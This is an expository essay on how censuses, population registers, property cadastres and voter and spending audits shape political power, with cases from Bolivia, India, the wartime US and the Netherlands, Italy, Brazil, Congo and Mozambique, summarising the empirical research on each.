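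In Bolivia, the opposition wanted a new census. Santa Cruz, a lowland department and the opposition's main base, had grown quickly through migration since the 2012 census. It stood to gain seats and a larger share of the tax money that the national government divides by population. The slower-growing highland departments, where the ruling Movement for Socialism was strong, stood to lose. In 2022 President Luis Arce's government postponed that year's census to 2024, saying that the pandemic had delayed preparations. Opposition leaders suspected that Arce wanted to fight the 2025 election with the old distribution of seats.

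They called a strike in October 2022 to demand a census in 2023. Protesters blocked roads in Santa Cruz for 36 days, and several people died in clashes. The government kept the census in 2024 but moved it forward to March, and the lower house passed a bill to redivide the seats before the 2025 election. The strike then ended.

The census found about 11.3 million Bolivians, well below official projections. Santa Cruz was now the largest department, with about 3.1 million people, but its leaders had expected more and disputed the result. The Movement for Socialism lost the presidency in 2025, though an economic crisis and a split in the party harmed it far more than any reallocation of seats.

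Local office-holders in Santa Cruz, who were also challengers to the national government, were willing to shut down their own economy to get a better count. The national ruler controlled the statistics office and had reason to wait.

### India's delayed census and its new seats

India has counted its people regularly but stopped using the results to divide seats among its states. Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, explains that the constitution requires a new division after every census. In 1976, during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, parliament froze each state's share at its 1971 level. The stated reason was that states that promoted family planning should not lose seats to states that did not. Later governments kept the freeze, and in 2001 parliament extended it until the first census after 2026.

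Southern states expected to lose from a new division of seats, because their birth rates fell earlier. At the 2011 census, Tamil Nadu in the south had one seat for every 1.85 million people, while Uttar Pradesh in the north had one for every 2.5 million. Dividing the present 543 seats by population would give Uttar Pradesh 89 instead of 80 and Rajasthan 30 instead of 25, and would cut Tamil Nadu's 39, according to Mohan (2026), in *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India’s electoral map*. The national ruling party, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), governs most of the northern states that would gain, so it stood to benefit from newer figures. The regional parties that govern in the south had reason to resist them.

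The distribution of tax revenue has followed population more closely than the distribution of seats has. Since 2020, the commission that recommends how to share central taxes among the states has used 2011 population figures, which take account of the north's growth. It also gives extra weight to states that have brought down their birth rates, which compensates the south.

The government postponed the 2021 census because of Covid-19, so the last count was in 2011. The Hitavada's *POPULATION CENSUS from January 25 to February 28, 2027* (2026) gives the new dates for most of the country. Snowbound areas and several states with elections early in 2027, including Uttar Pradesh, have a separate timetable. Enumerators will use a mobile application for the first time. They will also record caste, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 Phase 1 completed in 23 States and UTs* (2026).

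The delay brought forward the end of the freeze on seats. The freeze was to end with the first census after 2026, which would have been the 2031 census if the 2021 one had been held on time. Once the 2021 census was postponed to 2027, it became the one that would end the freeze. The delay also hurt poor families. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated in 2020 that more than 100 million people were missing out on subsidised food because the government still used the 2011 population to decide how many people to cover.

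Modi's government wanted to settle the terms for redividing parliamentary seats before the new census figures arrived. Its first attempt, a bill in April 2026, would have enlarged the lower house to as many as 850 members without guaranteeing each state's share. A research note reproduced in Nagaland Post's *131st Constitution Amendment and Delimitation Bills* (2026) pointed out that a simple majority in parliament could have decided when to redivide the seats and which census to use. Any future government could have picked the count that suited it. The bill won 298 votes to 230, short of the two-thirds it needed.

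The second version raises every state's seats by 50 per cent, which leaves their shares unchanged. As introduced, it would keep those shares fixed until 2051, according to Sam's *From Population-Based Redistribution To 50% Seat Hike* (2026). The lower house passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than it needed according to Prokerala's *Rajya Sabha* (2026). The upper house passed it on 3 December. At least half of the state legislatures must still ratify the expansion, but The Express Tribune's *India's parliament approves landmark bills to expand legislatures, redraw electoral map* (2026) calls this a formality because Modi's alliance controls enough of them.

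Under this plan Uttar Pradesh will have 120 seats, although its population would entitle it to about 133. The BJP thus gave up the gains that dividing seats by current population would have brought its northern strongholds. The Express Tribune still expects the party to benefit from the changes, which also reserve a third of seats for women.

Opposition parties are most worried about boundaries. A commission will redraw every constituency using the latest published census, which will be the 2011 one unless the 2027 results come out first. The central government will set up the commission, and a sitting or former Supreme Court judge will lead it, according to Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026). In ABC News' *India’s lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* (2026), critics warn of gerrymandering (drawing boundaries to favour one party), while the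 home minister, Amit Shah, promises that the government will not interfere. Like the American law of 1929, the Indian compromise ends a dispute between states but shifts it to how boundaries are drawn within each state.

### When census totals locate people: Japanese Americans

Totals for a very small area can also help a government find people. Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau began publishing tables on Japanese Americans from the 1940 census. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented in *After Pearl Harbor* (2000) how the Bureau then gave the army counts for areas as small as a city block and sent a senior official to California to help plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1942 the army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens, and the government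 detained them in camps.

An officer who knew that 40 Japanese Americans lived on a block would know where to post the order to leave and how many buses to send, even though block counts contained no names and the law at the time forbade the Bureau to disclose individual answers.

Congress lifted the ban in March 1942 with the Second War Powers Act. In a later paper, *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (2007), Seltzer and Anderson used archival records to show that in August 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, along with details such as age and occupation. Seltzer and Anderson did not establish that the army received names from the West Coast.

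People who answered the 1940 census had relied on a proclamation in which President Franklin Roosevelt promised that nobody could be harmed by giving the information. The same government, still under Roosevelt, later changed the rules and made the old answers available for a new purpose.

The army could probably have carried out the removal without the census, though more slowly, because many Japanese Americans lived in well-known neighbourhoods and most obeyed the posted orders to report. Political decisions determined whether removal happened. Hawaii had more residents of Japanese ancestry than the West Coast did, and the same census had counted them, but the authorities there detained only a small fraction. Hawaii's economy depended on their labour, and its military governor opposed mass removal.

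### The Dutch register under German occupation

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1936 they used a separate card for each person and forwarded it when that person moved to another town. The cards recorded religion as well as name, birth and address. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of these registers, was proud of their accuracy. Lentz also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, but the Dutch government rejected it shortly before the war because it did not want to treat citizens like suspects.

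When Germany invaded in May 1940, the Dutch government fled to London and left its registers behind. In January 1941 the occupation authorities ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality. About 160,000 people did so, and the Germans classed some 140,000 of them as full Jews. Very few refused, probably in part because officials could compare the forms with the cards they already had. The occupiers also introduced Lentz's identity card and marked Jews' cards with a J. In Amsterdam, city officials drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents.

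Dutch politicians had built the register to run schools, taxes and elections. Its later use benefited an occupier they had not planned for and gave them no power over their rivals. A government can limit what its own officials do with a register, but those limits last only as long as someone enforces them.

The same records threatened the resistance, the occupiers' main challenger inside the country. Its members supplied false identity cards to Jews, to men avoiding forced labour and to one another. A policeman who doubted a card could check it against the registry, where a false card had no matching entry.

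On 27 March 1943 a group led by the artist Willem Arondéus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen attacked the Amsterdam registry. They arrived in police uniforms, sedated the guards, threw the cards on the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen took their time and then soaked the files. By the usual estimate, the raid destroyed about 15 per cent of the records.

The resistance raid on Amsterdam's population register came late for the city's Jews. Deportations had begun in July 1942, and the Germans had already deported about half of the people they would eventually deport from the Netherlands. They caught most of the raiders and executed twelve men. Copies of the identity-card records also survived in The Hague. In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the building that held these copies, killing about 60 people who worked there.

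### Does the register explain the Dutch death rate?

About 102,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, or 73 per cent, died in the Holocaust. The figure was about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) cites the quality of Dutch registration as one reason for the gap.

Comparing three countries cannot isolate the effect of the register, however. Belgium also had municipal population registers, though they did not record religion. France had no such register, but in October 1940 the police in and around Paris ordered Jews to report and made a card file of almost 150,000 people. For the great round-up of July 1942, they pulled about 27,000 of these cards and arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others had heard warnings and left home. An occupier could therefore build a good list quickly without a population register,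 but could still fail to catch many of the people on it.

Historians have offered several other explanations. In a 2011 study comparing the three countries, Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller stress how the occupiers organised the deportations. German police in the Netherlands worked with little interference, while in France they depended on the Vichy government, which became less cooperative after the summer of 1942. The Germans also handed out temporary exemptions in the Netherlands, which persuaded many Jews to wait instead of hiding. In Belgium, many Jews were recent immigrants who distrusted the authorities and went into hiding earlier.

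Other research compares places within the Netherlands. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), Marnix Croes found that the share of Jews who survived ranged from roughly one in five in parts of the north to about half in parts of the south. Croes links part of the difference to how fiercely the German security police in each region hunted for people in hiding. In *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), Robert Braun found that Jews were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near churches of the local Christian minority, such as Catholic churches in a mostly Protestant area. Braun reasons that these communities were close-knit enough to hide people in secret.

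Every Dutch municipality kept the same kind of register, so registration can hardly explain why survival differed so much between them. Registration may still have raised the death rate everywhere, and a comparison between Dutch towns could not detect that. The within-country studies show that other causes mattered a great deal, but they do not rule out an effect of the register.

The register probably mattered most at the beginning. While people still lived at their registered address, the authorities could quickly summon them in batches or send police to the door, which left families less time to find a hiding place. About 28,000 Jews hid, and more than half of them survived. Once they had left home, their cards showed only an old address, and the police turned to informers and to bounty hunters, whom they paid for each person caught.

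## Property registers, tax enforcement and local elections

Unlike people on the Dutch population register, who had no way to remove the occupiers who used it, property owners can vote against an elected mayor who uses a register to tax them. A mayor who tracks down unregistered buildings angers their owners but may please everyone who was already paying the tax.

### Italy's search for ghost buildings

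Italian owners must enter a new building in the land register within 30 days of finishing it. Its recorded value then counts towards local property tax, income tax and a waste charge, so an owner who doesn't register saves money every year. In 2006 the national government won approval for a search for these unregistered "ghost buildings". The Agenzia del Territorio, the national agency that kept the register, began publishing the results in 2007.

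The agency first combined its land and building maps into one map of every building it knew about. It then took aerial photographs of the country at 50-centimetre resolution and compared them with the map. A building that appeared in a photograph but not on the map was a ghost building, unless it was a type that owners did not have to register, such as a greenhouse, a henhouse or an unfinished house. The search also caught large extensions to registered buildings.

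By the end of 2010, officials had found more than two million parcels (plots in the land register) with unregistered buildings. They published lists of the parcels, without the owners' names, and gave owners until 30 April 2011 to register. Owners who registered by then owed back taxes from 2007 onward and a penalty for paying late. After the deadline, inspectors estimated the taxable value of buildings that were still unregistered and charged the owners for the inspection.

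Owners had registered about 40 per cent of the ghost buildings by the end of 2011, and the programme raised an extra 472 million euros that year. *Ghost-House Busters* (Casaburi and Troiano, 2015) estimates that about 65 per cent of this came from local taxes. The average owner of a newly registered building paid about 528 euros more a year.

Town halls told owners about the lists, helped with inspections and collected overdue local taxes. Mayors often took credit for the results, and some for the aerial photographs, although they had no official part in finding the buildings.

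### How the mayors fared

The economists Casaburi and Troiano studied whether the programme helped or hurt mayors at the next election. They compared towns by the number of ghost buildings the agency had found, most of which dated from before the mayor's time. Comparing towns by how many owners registered could have been misleading, because a capable mayor might both persuade more owners to register and win more votes for other reasons. On average, 2.7 per cent of a town's parcels had a ghost building, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points.

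They used difference-in-differences. They compared how often each town re-elected its mayor before the programme, going back to 1993, and after it began, then tested whether the change was larger in towns with more ghost buildings. Italian mayors could serve only two terms in a row, so the results apply to mayors finishing their first term.

A town with one standard deviation more ghost buildings became 2.2 percentage points more likely to re-elect its mayor. The abstract of the published version, Casaburi and Troiano (2016), gives this as a 4.8 per cent increase, relative to the average re-election rate of 45.4 per cent. Challengers also did worse in towns with more ghost buildings, where fewer candidates stood and the winner's margin grew. In towns with more than 15,000 people, where a second round is possible, run-offs became 18 per cent less likely.

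The main threat to this result is that towns with many hidden buildings, which are most common in the south, might have been changing in other ways. Casaburi and Troiano compared towns within the same broad part of Italy and found no sign that re-election rates were diverging before the programme. The result looks fairly secure, but the effect is modest, and up to two-thirds of it could come from more mayors standing again. Since nearly every town was searched, the comparison also cannot show how mayors as a whole would have done without a search.

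The mayors gained from information that a national agency had gathered, but whether national incumbents also gained is unknown. Governments of the right and left alternated in Rome while the programme was running, so voters could not easily credit either side.

### Why voters might reward enforcement

Catching tax evaders does not necessarily win votes, because people facing a large loss usually fight harder than those expecting a small gain. Each owner of a ghost building lost hundreds of euros a year, while each neighbour gained only a small share of the town's extra revenue.

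Casaburi and Troiano doubt that the whole effect came from voters liking what the money bought. One standard deviation more ghost buildings raised a town's spending by only about 1 per cent. Honest taxpayers also did not get a tax cut, because a 2008 law had largely frozen local tax rates.

Casaburi and Troiano infer, mostly by ruling out other explanations, that many voters simply liked to see evaders pay. Some survey evidence supports this. About 76 per cent of respondents to a Bank of Italy survey thought fighting tax evasion should be among the government's main priorities. The programme also helped mayors less in regions where people were more willing to justify cheating on tax. Where this tolerance was one standard deviation higher, the effect on re-election was about 60 per cent smaller.

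The effect was also larger by a similar amount in towns that spent their budgeted money faster, which Casaburi and Troiano use as a measure of how well a town delivers services. Voters may be more willing to support tax collection when they expect something in return. However, both differences are only weakly significant, and the survey measures tolerance for 19 regions rather than for individual towns.

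Voters may also have given mayors too much credit. In one of Casaburi and Troiano's models, voters see that more buildings are being registered but cannot tell how much of this is the mayor's doing. They conclude that their mayor is tougher on evasion than they had thought.

Mayors gained least where people tolerate evasion. This counts against the more cynical explanation that they won votes by quietly sparing the owners on the list, since they should then have gained most in those places. Where the registration rate was 18 percentage points higher, the re-election rate was also 3.1 points higher, though this could be because good mayors achieve both.

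Five senators from Fratelli d'Italia, the party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, have since proposed another search for undeclared buildings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parliament under pressure on ghost properties*. Their budget amendment would have the national revenue agency use digital image analysis, which should produce fewer false matches than the old method. Estimates put the number of irregular properties at about 4 million. Owners would have seven months from notification to update the register, after which the agency would assign a value based on the highest rate in the area. The Senate had not yet voted on the amendment when the article appeared.

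Mayors would again have to deal with buildings that also break planning rules. That could lose them more votes than tax collection does, because Italian law requires buildings that are not in the city plan to be demolished.

### Why many Brazilian mayors leave the register alone

In Italy, the national government funded and ran the search. In Brazil, each municipality keeps its own property register and collects its own tax on urban land and buildings, so a mayor who wants better records has to order the work and take responsibility for it.

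The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Tax* reports that many Brazilian mayors avoid proposing revisions to the property tax because such proposals provoke strong reactions. Municipal councils must also approve new valuations, which gives property owners another chance to block them. By one estimate, municipal property registers cover only about 60 per cent of urban property. Registered values also fall far behind the market. In the 1990s Porto Alegre updated its values more regularly than most cities, yet it still valued homes at only 19 per cent of their sale prices. According to *Property Tax*, more than half of Brazil's municipalities collected no more than 5 US dollars per person from the tax.

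Christensen and Garfias (2021), in *The Politics of Property Taxation*, study how electoral incentives affect this "fiscal infrastructure", the records and offices that make property taxable. In the state of Minas Gerais, municipalities tend to collect less property tax in mayoral election years than in the three years before, which suggests that mayors fear a backlash from voters. Municipalities collect more when the mayor has more allies on the council.

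Updating a cadastre raises property tax revenue, but slowly. *Embracing modernity pays*, a study of a Mexican programme that began in 2010, found that municipalities that modernised their cadastres collected 10 per cent more property tax within five years and 30 per cent more after eight. Mexican mayors usually serve three-year terms, so a mayor who starts the work may leave most of the extra revenue to a successor.

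Brazilian mayors seem to risk stricter tax collection when they run short of other money. Ferraz, Foremny and Santini (2024), in *Losing to Gain*, found that municipalities that gained national funds after a population update spent them and left taxes unchanged. Those that lost funds improved their property registers, pursued people who had not paid and collected more tax.

Wealthy residents may also benefit from an inaccurate register. In a standard economic model of democracy, a wider gap between rich and poor leads the majority to vote for higher taxes. Hollenbach and Silva (2019), in *Fiscal Capacity and Inequality*, argue that the rich can respond by weakening the offices that collect the taxes. A high tax rate does little harm to someone whose house is missing from the register or recorded at half its size.

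The study tested this on more than 5,500 Brazilian municipalities, using the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). In its model for 2010, an otherwise typical municipality with a Gini of 0.45 collects about 55,000 reais in property tax, and one with a Gini of 0.52 collects about 36,000. Unequal municipalities were also less likely to apply for a federal programme to modernise their tax offices, which suggests that the mayors who passed up this help did not want the revenue. Having a left-wing mayor made no clear difference to how much a municipality collected.

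Some officials have sold favours to property owners. In 2014, prosecutors in São Paulo were investigating city tax inspectors suspected of recording only half of a building's area. The owner allegedly paid them a one-time bribe equal to half the annual tax, and was then billed for only the other half each year. This case involves inspectors enriching themselves, and it does not show that rich residents set out to weaken the tax office.

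The statistical evidence is mixed too. When Hollenbach and Silva followed the same municipalities over 1991, 2000 and 2010, those that became more unequal collected less property tax. When they used only 2000 and 2010, the result reversed. They suggest that Bolsa Família, a national programme of cash payments to poor families that began in 2003, may have contributed to the reversal, but they could not test this. It is fairly clear that unequal places in Brazil collect less property tax, but less clear that inequality is the reason.

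A weak register may protect rich owners at the expense of voters who want more public spending. These owners are in a similar position to the French landowners who tolerated a cadastre as long as the land tax stayed low. Brazilian mayors can also lose votes over another kind of public record, federal audits of municipal spending.

### A first tax campaign in Congo

Most Italian property was on the register before the search began, but in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the government had never tried to tax more than a few commercial buildings. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central launched the first citywide property tax campaign and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods would have it. Collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house wall and asked for payment on the spot. The researcher Jonathan Weigel, writing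 for the World Bank, put the tax at about 2 dollars per household, roughly the median daily income.

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, reports that 11.6 per cent of owners paid the property tax in neighbourhoods with the tax campaign, against 0.1 per cent elsewhere. The payments came to just under 5 per cent of the provincial government's revenue. Residents did not report more bribes.

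The experiment also tested the bargaining argument about taxes and representation. The provincial government held public meetings about taxes and spending, and put a box in the city centre where people could leave anonymous evaluations of its work for the governor. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or submit an evaluation, an increase of 31 per cent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

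Most comments at the meetings asked for more public services or more inclusive politics in return for paying tax in future. One resident asked why people should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods. Owners the collectors had registered took part more than those they had not, but owners who had paid took part no more than those who had not paid. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because registered owners who have not yet paid can still threaten to withhold the money. But some participants had already paid, and participation rose most in neighbourhoods that had previously had little contact with the state, so the campaign may also have convinced some people that the government was capable enough to be worth petitioning.

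It is unclear whether the provincial government gained or lost politically. It faced more demands, but residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that it collected more revenue and lost less of it to leakage. Weigel did not measure votes, and the government itself had provided the meetings and the box, so the experiment offers little evidence on whether taxation leads to protest or helps an opposition party. Neighbourhood chiefs may have lost some standing, since taxed residents reported dealing with them less.

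The campaign was also the first of its kind. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, points out that the results therefore cannot show whether people keep demanding more once they are used to tax collectors.

The chiefs later proved useful as tax collectors. *Local Elites as State Capacity*, by Balan, Bergeron and colleagues, reports an experiment in a Congolese city that assigned some neighbourhoods to state agents and others to city chiefs. Where chiefs collected the tax, compliance was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 43 per cent higher, though the chiefs also took more bribes. The government raised more by relying on chiefs, who know their neighbours, although a cadastre is supposed to free it from that dependence.

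### Two messages in Mozambique

In *Tax morale, public goods, and politics*, Sandholtz and Vicente (2026) tested two ways that a mayor who cannot enforce a tax might persuade people to pay it. They ran the study in late 2022 in Quelimane, a Mozambican city of about 500,000 people. The mayor at the time belonged to RENAMO, the largest opposition party in a country that FRELIMO has ruled since independence. The mayor was therefore a local incumbent from a party that was a challenger nationally.

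In 2020 the city's tax office received property tax from only 515 people. In a representative survey of 922 owners, just 8 per cent said anyone had ever assessed their property. On average they thought the annual tax was about 15 per cent of a property's value, although the actual rate for homes was 0.4 per cent. More than half said the government had never repaired their street, and 62 per cent said it had never collected their rubbish.

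Interviewers told all the owners about the tax rate and the city's budget. They also gave a randomly chosen quarter a message about public services, with a list and photographs of roads, drains and other works the city had completed. Another quarter heard a message about political autonomy. Interviewers told these owners that 70 per cent of the city's budget came from the national government, which made the city politically dependent, and showed them pictures of the mayor at rallies. One quarter heard both messages, and the last quarter heard neither.

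The researchers asked owners whether they would pay the tax if assessors came. They also gave each owner 100 meticais (about 1.60 US dollars) and invited them to put some into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among ten players. Players got back only a fifth of each metical they put in, so contributing meant giving up money to benefit the group. Owners also marked a mock ballot.

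| Outcome | Owners who heard neither message | Change with services message | Change with autonomy message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to pay property tax | 61.8% | +10.4 points | +3.9 points (n.s.) |
| Put money in the pot | 32.4% | +10.7 points | +2.8 points (n.s.) |
| Chose an opposition party for the city | 54.3% | +3.1 points (n.s.) | +5.4 points (n.s.) |
| Chose an opposition party nationally | 44.0% | +5.6 points (n.s.) | +9.6 points |

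*n.s. = not statistically significant, so the change could easily be due to chance.*

The message about services made people more willing to pay but did not clearly change how they voted. The message about autonomy moved votes towards the national opposition without making people more willing to pay. Owners who heard both were no more willing to pay than those who heard neither, perhaps because the message about autonomy made them doubt that the city would spend the money well.

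The two messages' effects on the national vote were 9.6 and 5.6 points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The study also measured intentions, since the researchers had no tax records from after the survey. Still, it suggests that a mayor can ask for taxes without losing support, at least when the mayor only asks, as nobody in the experiment received a tax bill.

### Would enforcement win votes where services are poor?

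Widespread tax evasion may be the biggest obstacle to repeating the Italian result in a poorer city. In Italy only a small share of parcels had hidden buildings, so most voters could welcome the crackdown at no cost to themselves. In Manaus, a large Brazilian city, fewer than half of taxpayers paid their property tax in 2017, according to Kresch, Walker and colleagues (2021). In Kananga almost nobody had paid. A mayor who enforces the tax in such places sends new bills to most voters and has few honest taxpayers to please.

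None of these studies tests this directly. Casaburi and Troiano suggest that mayors in other rich countries might gain more than Italian mayors did, because Italy is known for tolerating evasion. They leave open whether the gain shrinks as evasion becomes more common.

Evaders in poorer cities may also attract more sympathy. Voters might welcome enforcement against the owner of an undeclared villa but not against a neighbour who is short of cash. *Taxing Property in Developing Countries*, a study of Mexico, concludes that the harm stricter enforcement does to households outweighs the value of the extra revenue, because threats of fines and seizure hurt people who have not paid. Raising the tax rate, by contrast, did more good than harm.

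The evidence on services is harder to interpret. In Italy, enforcement won more votes where towns delivered services faster, which suggests that it would win fewer where services are poor. In Quelimane, however, the message about services raised contributions only among owners who had seen little of the city's work. Both findings can be true, because owners with no drains or rubbish collection had the most to learn from photographs of new works but may not stay persuaded if none of those works reaches their street.

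Better public services do not always raise tax compliance. Sandholtz and Vicente list studies from several developing countries in which new services did raise it. But Brockmeyer, Garfias and Suárez Serrato (2024), in *The Fiscal Contract up Close*, found no such rise in Mexico City, even though the government's investments there greatly improved access to infrastructure.

Credit for an incumbent's work may go to politicians at another level of government. Italian mayors won votes with the help of a national agency's search. In Quelimane, the message about the city's own public works raised satisfaction with the municipal government by 6.7 percentage points and with the national government, run by the mayor's opponents, by 9.2 points.

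## Voter-roll audits, spending audits and voting machines in Brazil

National bodies control Brazil's electoral roll, audits of federal money and voting machines, so mayors have much less say over these than over their towns' property registers, which they can leave out of date. Since the 1990s, those bodies have removed voters from the rolls, published what auditors found in town halls and replaced paper ballots with machines. Mayors were usually the incumbents with the most to lose from these changes.

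### How to import a voter

*Voter Buying* (Hidalgo and Nichter 2015) describes a kind of fraud, which it calls voter buying, in which politicians reward outsiders for moving their registration into the politician's district and voting there. In vote buying, by contrast, politicians pay people already on the local roll to change their vote. Vote buying is risky under a secret ballot because the buyer can't see whether the voter kept the bargain. Voter buying avoids this risk when the outsiders already like the candidate or don't care who governs a town they don't live in, since they then have no reason to break the bargain.

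Brazil's rules made it fairly easy to transfer a voter's registration to another municipality. Voters had to apply in person at least 150 days before an election and declare that they had lived in the municipality for three months, but officials usually accepted the declaration without proof. Voters could also qualify through political or social ties instead of a home address. A judge in the state of Amazonas once approved a transfer because the applicant had a romantic relationship with someone in the town. In Pernambuco, prosecutors found operatives paying voters up to 40 reais (about 24 US dollars) to move their registration from Recife, the state capital, to a small municipality nearby.

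Small towns were the best targets because a few hundred votes could decide the result. In municipalities with fewer than 100,000 people, the median gap between the top two candidates for mayor in 2012 was 652 votes. Small municipalities around the state capitals also gained registered voters before municipal elections and lost them before federal ones.

Challengers bought voters too, but mayors could offer public jobs and benefits, and sometimes had influence over the clerks. The law allowed only court employees to staff the electoral offices that processed transfers, but the offices were short of people and borrowed workers from the town hall. In Caracol, a town of about 10,000 people, a municipal employee in the electoral office reportedly testified that the mayor had applied pressure to process illegal transfers.

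### What happened when the court checked the rolls

The Superior Electoral Court, an independent branch of the federal judiciary, runs Brazil's elections. Its national database already allowed it to find duplicate registrations and remove people who had died, but not to check whether a living voter with genuine papers lived in the municipality. To check residence, the court used voter audits, which required everyone on a municipality's roll to register again or be removed from it.

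The court ordered an audit of a municipality's voter roll if registered voters exceeded 80 per cent of the population and it met two further conditions, as most municipalities above 80 per cent did. The average ratio was about 74 per cent. A town above the limit has either few children or many voters who live elsewhere. In 2007 and 2008 the court carried out its largest wave of audits in decades, covering 23 per cent of Brazil's municipalities but only 5.4 per cent of its voters, because most of the places were small.

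Hidalgo and Nichter used this limit for a regression discontinuity on the 1,477 municipalities within four points of it. Crossing the limit raised the chance of an audit by 72 percentage points rather than 100, because some municipalities above it failed the other conditions and state courts ordered a few audits below it. The differences between municipalities above and below the limit therefore understate the effect of an audit, so they scaled them up.

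An audit cut the electorate by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the town's population, or about 1,900 voters in a typical municipality. A first-term mayor's chance of re-election in 2008 fell by 18 points, from 53 to 35 per cent. Some mayors may have decided not to run, though the estimate for this is imprecise. Those who did run lost about 5 points of vote share, which was more than the winning margin in over a third of that year's mayoral elections.

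The losses were concentrated where one would expect if mayors had been importing voters. In municipalities that had recently received more transfers than the median, an audit reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 32 percentage points. In the others, the estimate was 5 points and could easily be due to chance. The effect was also larger where many voters had recently left the rolls of neighbouring municipalities. It applied to the mayors personally, as Hidalgo and Nichter found little sign that an audit hurt the mayor's party where the mayor had reached the limit of two consecutive terms.

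Mayors could not have precisely targeted a ratio just below 80 per cent, because the last day for transfers was 6 May 2006 and the statistics office did not publish the population figure used in the ratio until the end of August. Such targeting would have spoiled the comparison, but there is no unusual cluster of towns just under the limit in the data.

Hidalgo and Nichter also tested other explanations. The effects of audits were no larger in places with more emigrants or old people, which is evidence that the audits did not mainly remove people who had moved to the cities or elderly supporters of the mayor who didn't bother to register again. The effects also did not depend on whether a town had a radio station, which suggests that mayors lost because their voters had been removed from the rolls, not because news of the audit embarrassed them.

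In their second design, Hidalgo and Nichter compared voting precincts within the same municipality in Bahia, where the court audited 42 per cent of municipalities. Nothing that affected a whole municipality equally could therefore explain the differences. In precincts that had taken in many voters from neighbouring municipalities, the mayor's vote share fell by 1.8 points for every 10 points of the roll that the audit removed. In other precincts there was no clear effect. This result is a correlation and covers only mayors who ran again, but it comes from different data and agrees with the result of the first design.

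No one has measured voter buying directly, so the whole argument rests on such patterns. One fits less well: audits cut the electorate by 11.3 points even in municipalities that had received few transfers, compared with 14.7 points elsewhere. Turnout also fell by only 6 points of population, about half as much as registration. Many of the removed names seem to have belonged to people who would not have voted anyway, and some probably belonged to genuine residents who did not register again. An audit that makes everyone reapply can remove lawful voters along with imported ones, which is also a central worry in India's contested roll revision.

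The audits' effect on the rolls also faded. The gap in registration between towns above and below the limit narrowed in the following years.

### A lottery for auditors

In 2003 the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva began auditing municipalities' spending of federal money. The Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal comptroller's office, chose the municipalities by public lottery, alongside the national lottery draws, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. The CGU first drew one municipality in each of 26 states and later drew 50 or 60 at a time from those with fewer than 450,000 people.

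Between 10 and 15 auditors then spent about ten days in each place. They went through the accounts, checked whether roads and clinics existed and heard residents' complaints. In São Francisco do Conde, in Bahia, they examined a nine-kilometre road that should have cost about 1 million reais. The town had paid 5 million to a firm with no construction experience, which had hired another firm to do the work for 1.8 million. The first firm had also given the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000 reais. The CGU sent its reports to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the municipal council, and gave summaries to the media.

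In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the lottery as an experiment. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again in October 2004. Auditors reported on 205 of these before the election and on the other 168 afterwards. Because chance decided the order, the later group shows how mayors would have fared if voters had not seen a report. The later audits also measured corruption in that group, so Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors with equally bad records across the two groups.

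On average, mayors whose audits were published before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines honest mayors with corrupt ones. Ferraz and Finan counted how many times each report described rigged contracts, diverted funds or inflated prices, and found an average of 1.7 violations per municipality.

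In the preferred estimate, publishing a report that found no violations raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and each violation lowered it by about 7. A mayor with one violation therefore had about the same chance as without a report, while two violations lowered it by about 7 points and three by about 14. Voters appear to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who exceeded it. Where the audit came after the election, re-election rates stayed near 40 per cent however corrupt the mayor was. J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil* interprets this as evidence that voters disliked corruption but did not know how much of it there was.

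The pattern is less certain than the lottery might suggest. The estimate of 7 points per violation is only weakly significant, and it excludes 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the estimate to about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

### Radio, pamphlets and fliers

Local radio made a large difference. Few Brazilians in small towns read newspapers, but AM stations carried local news and phone-in programmes where listeners complained about public services. About 27 per cent of the municipalities in the study had at least one station.

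| What the auditors found | Change in re-election chance, one local station | Change, no local station |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | +17 points | −6 points |
| Three violations | −16 points | −4 points |

The figures come from Ferraz and Finan's full sample. The figures for towns without a radio station are too small to distinguish from zero, and those for towns with one are only weakly significant. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio, so having a station might reflect some other difference, such as better-educated voters. The result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, income, population density and political competition.

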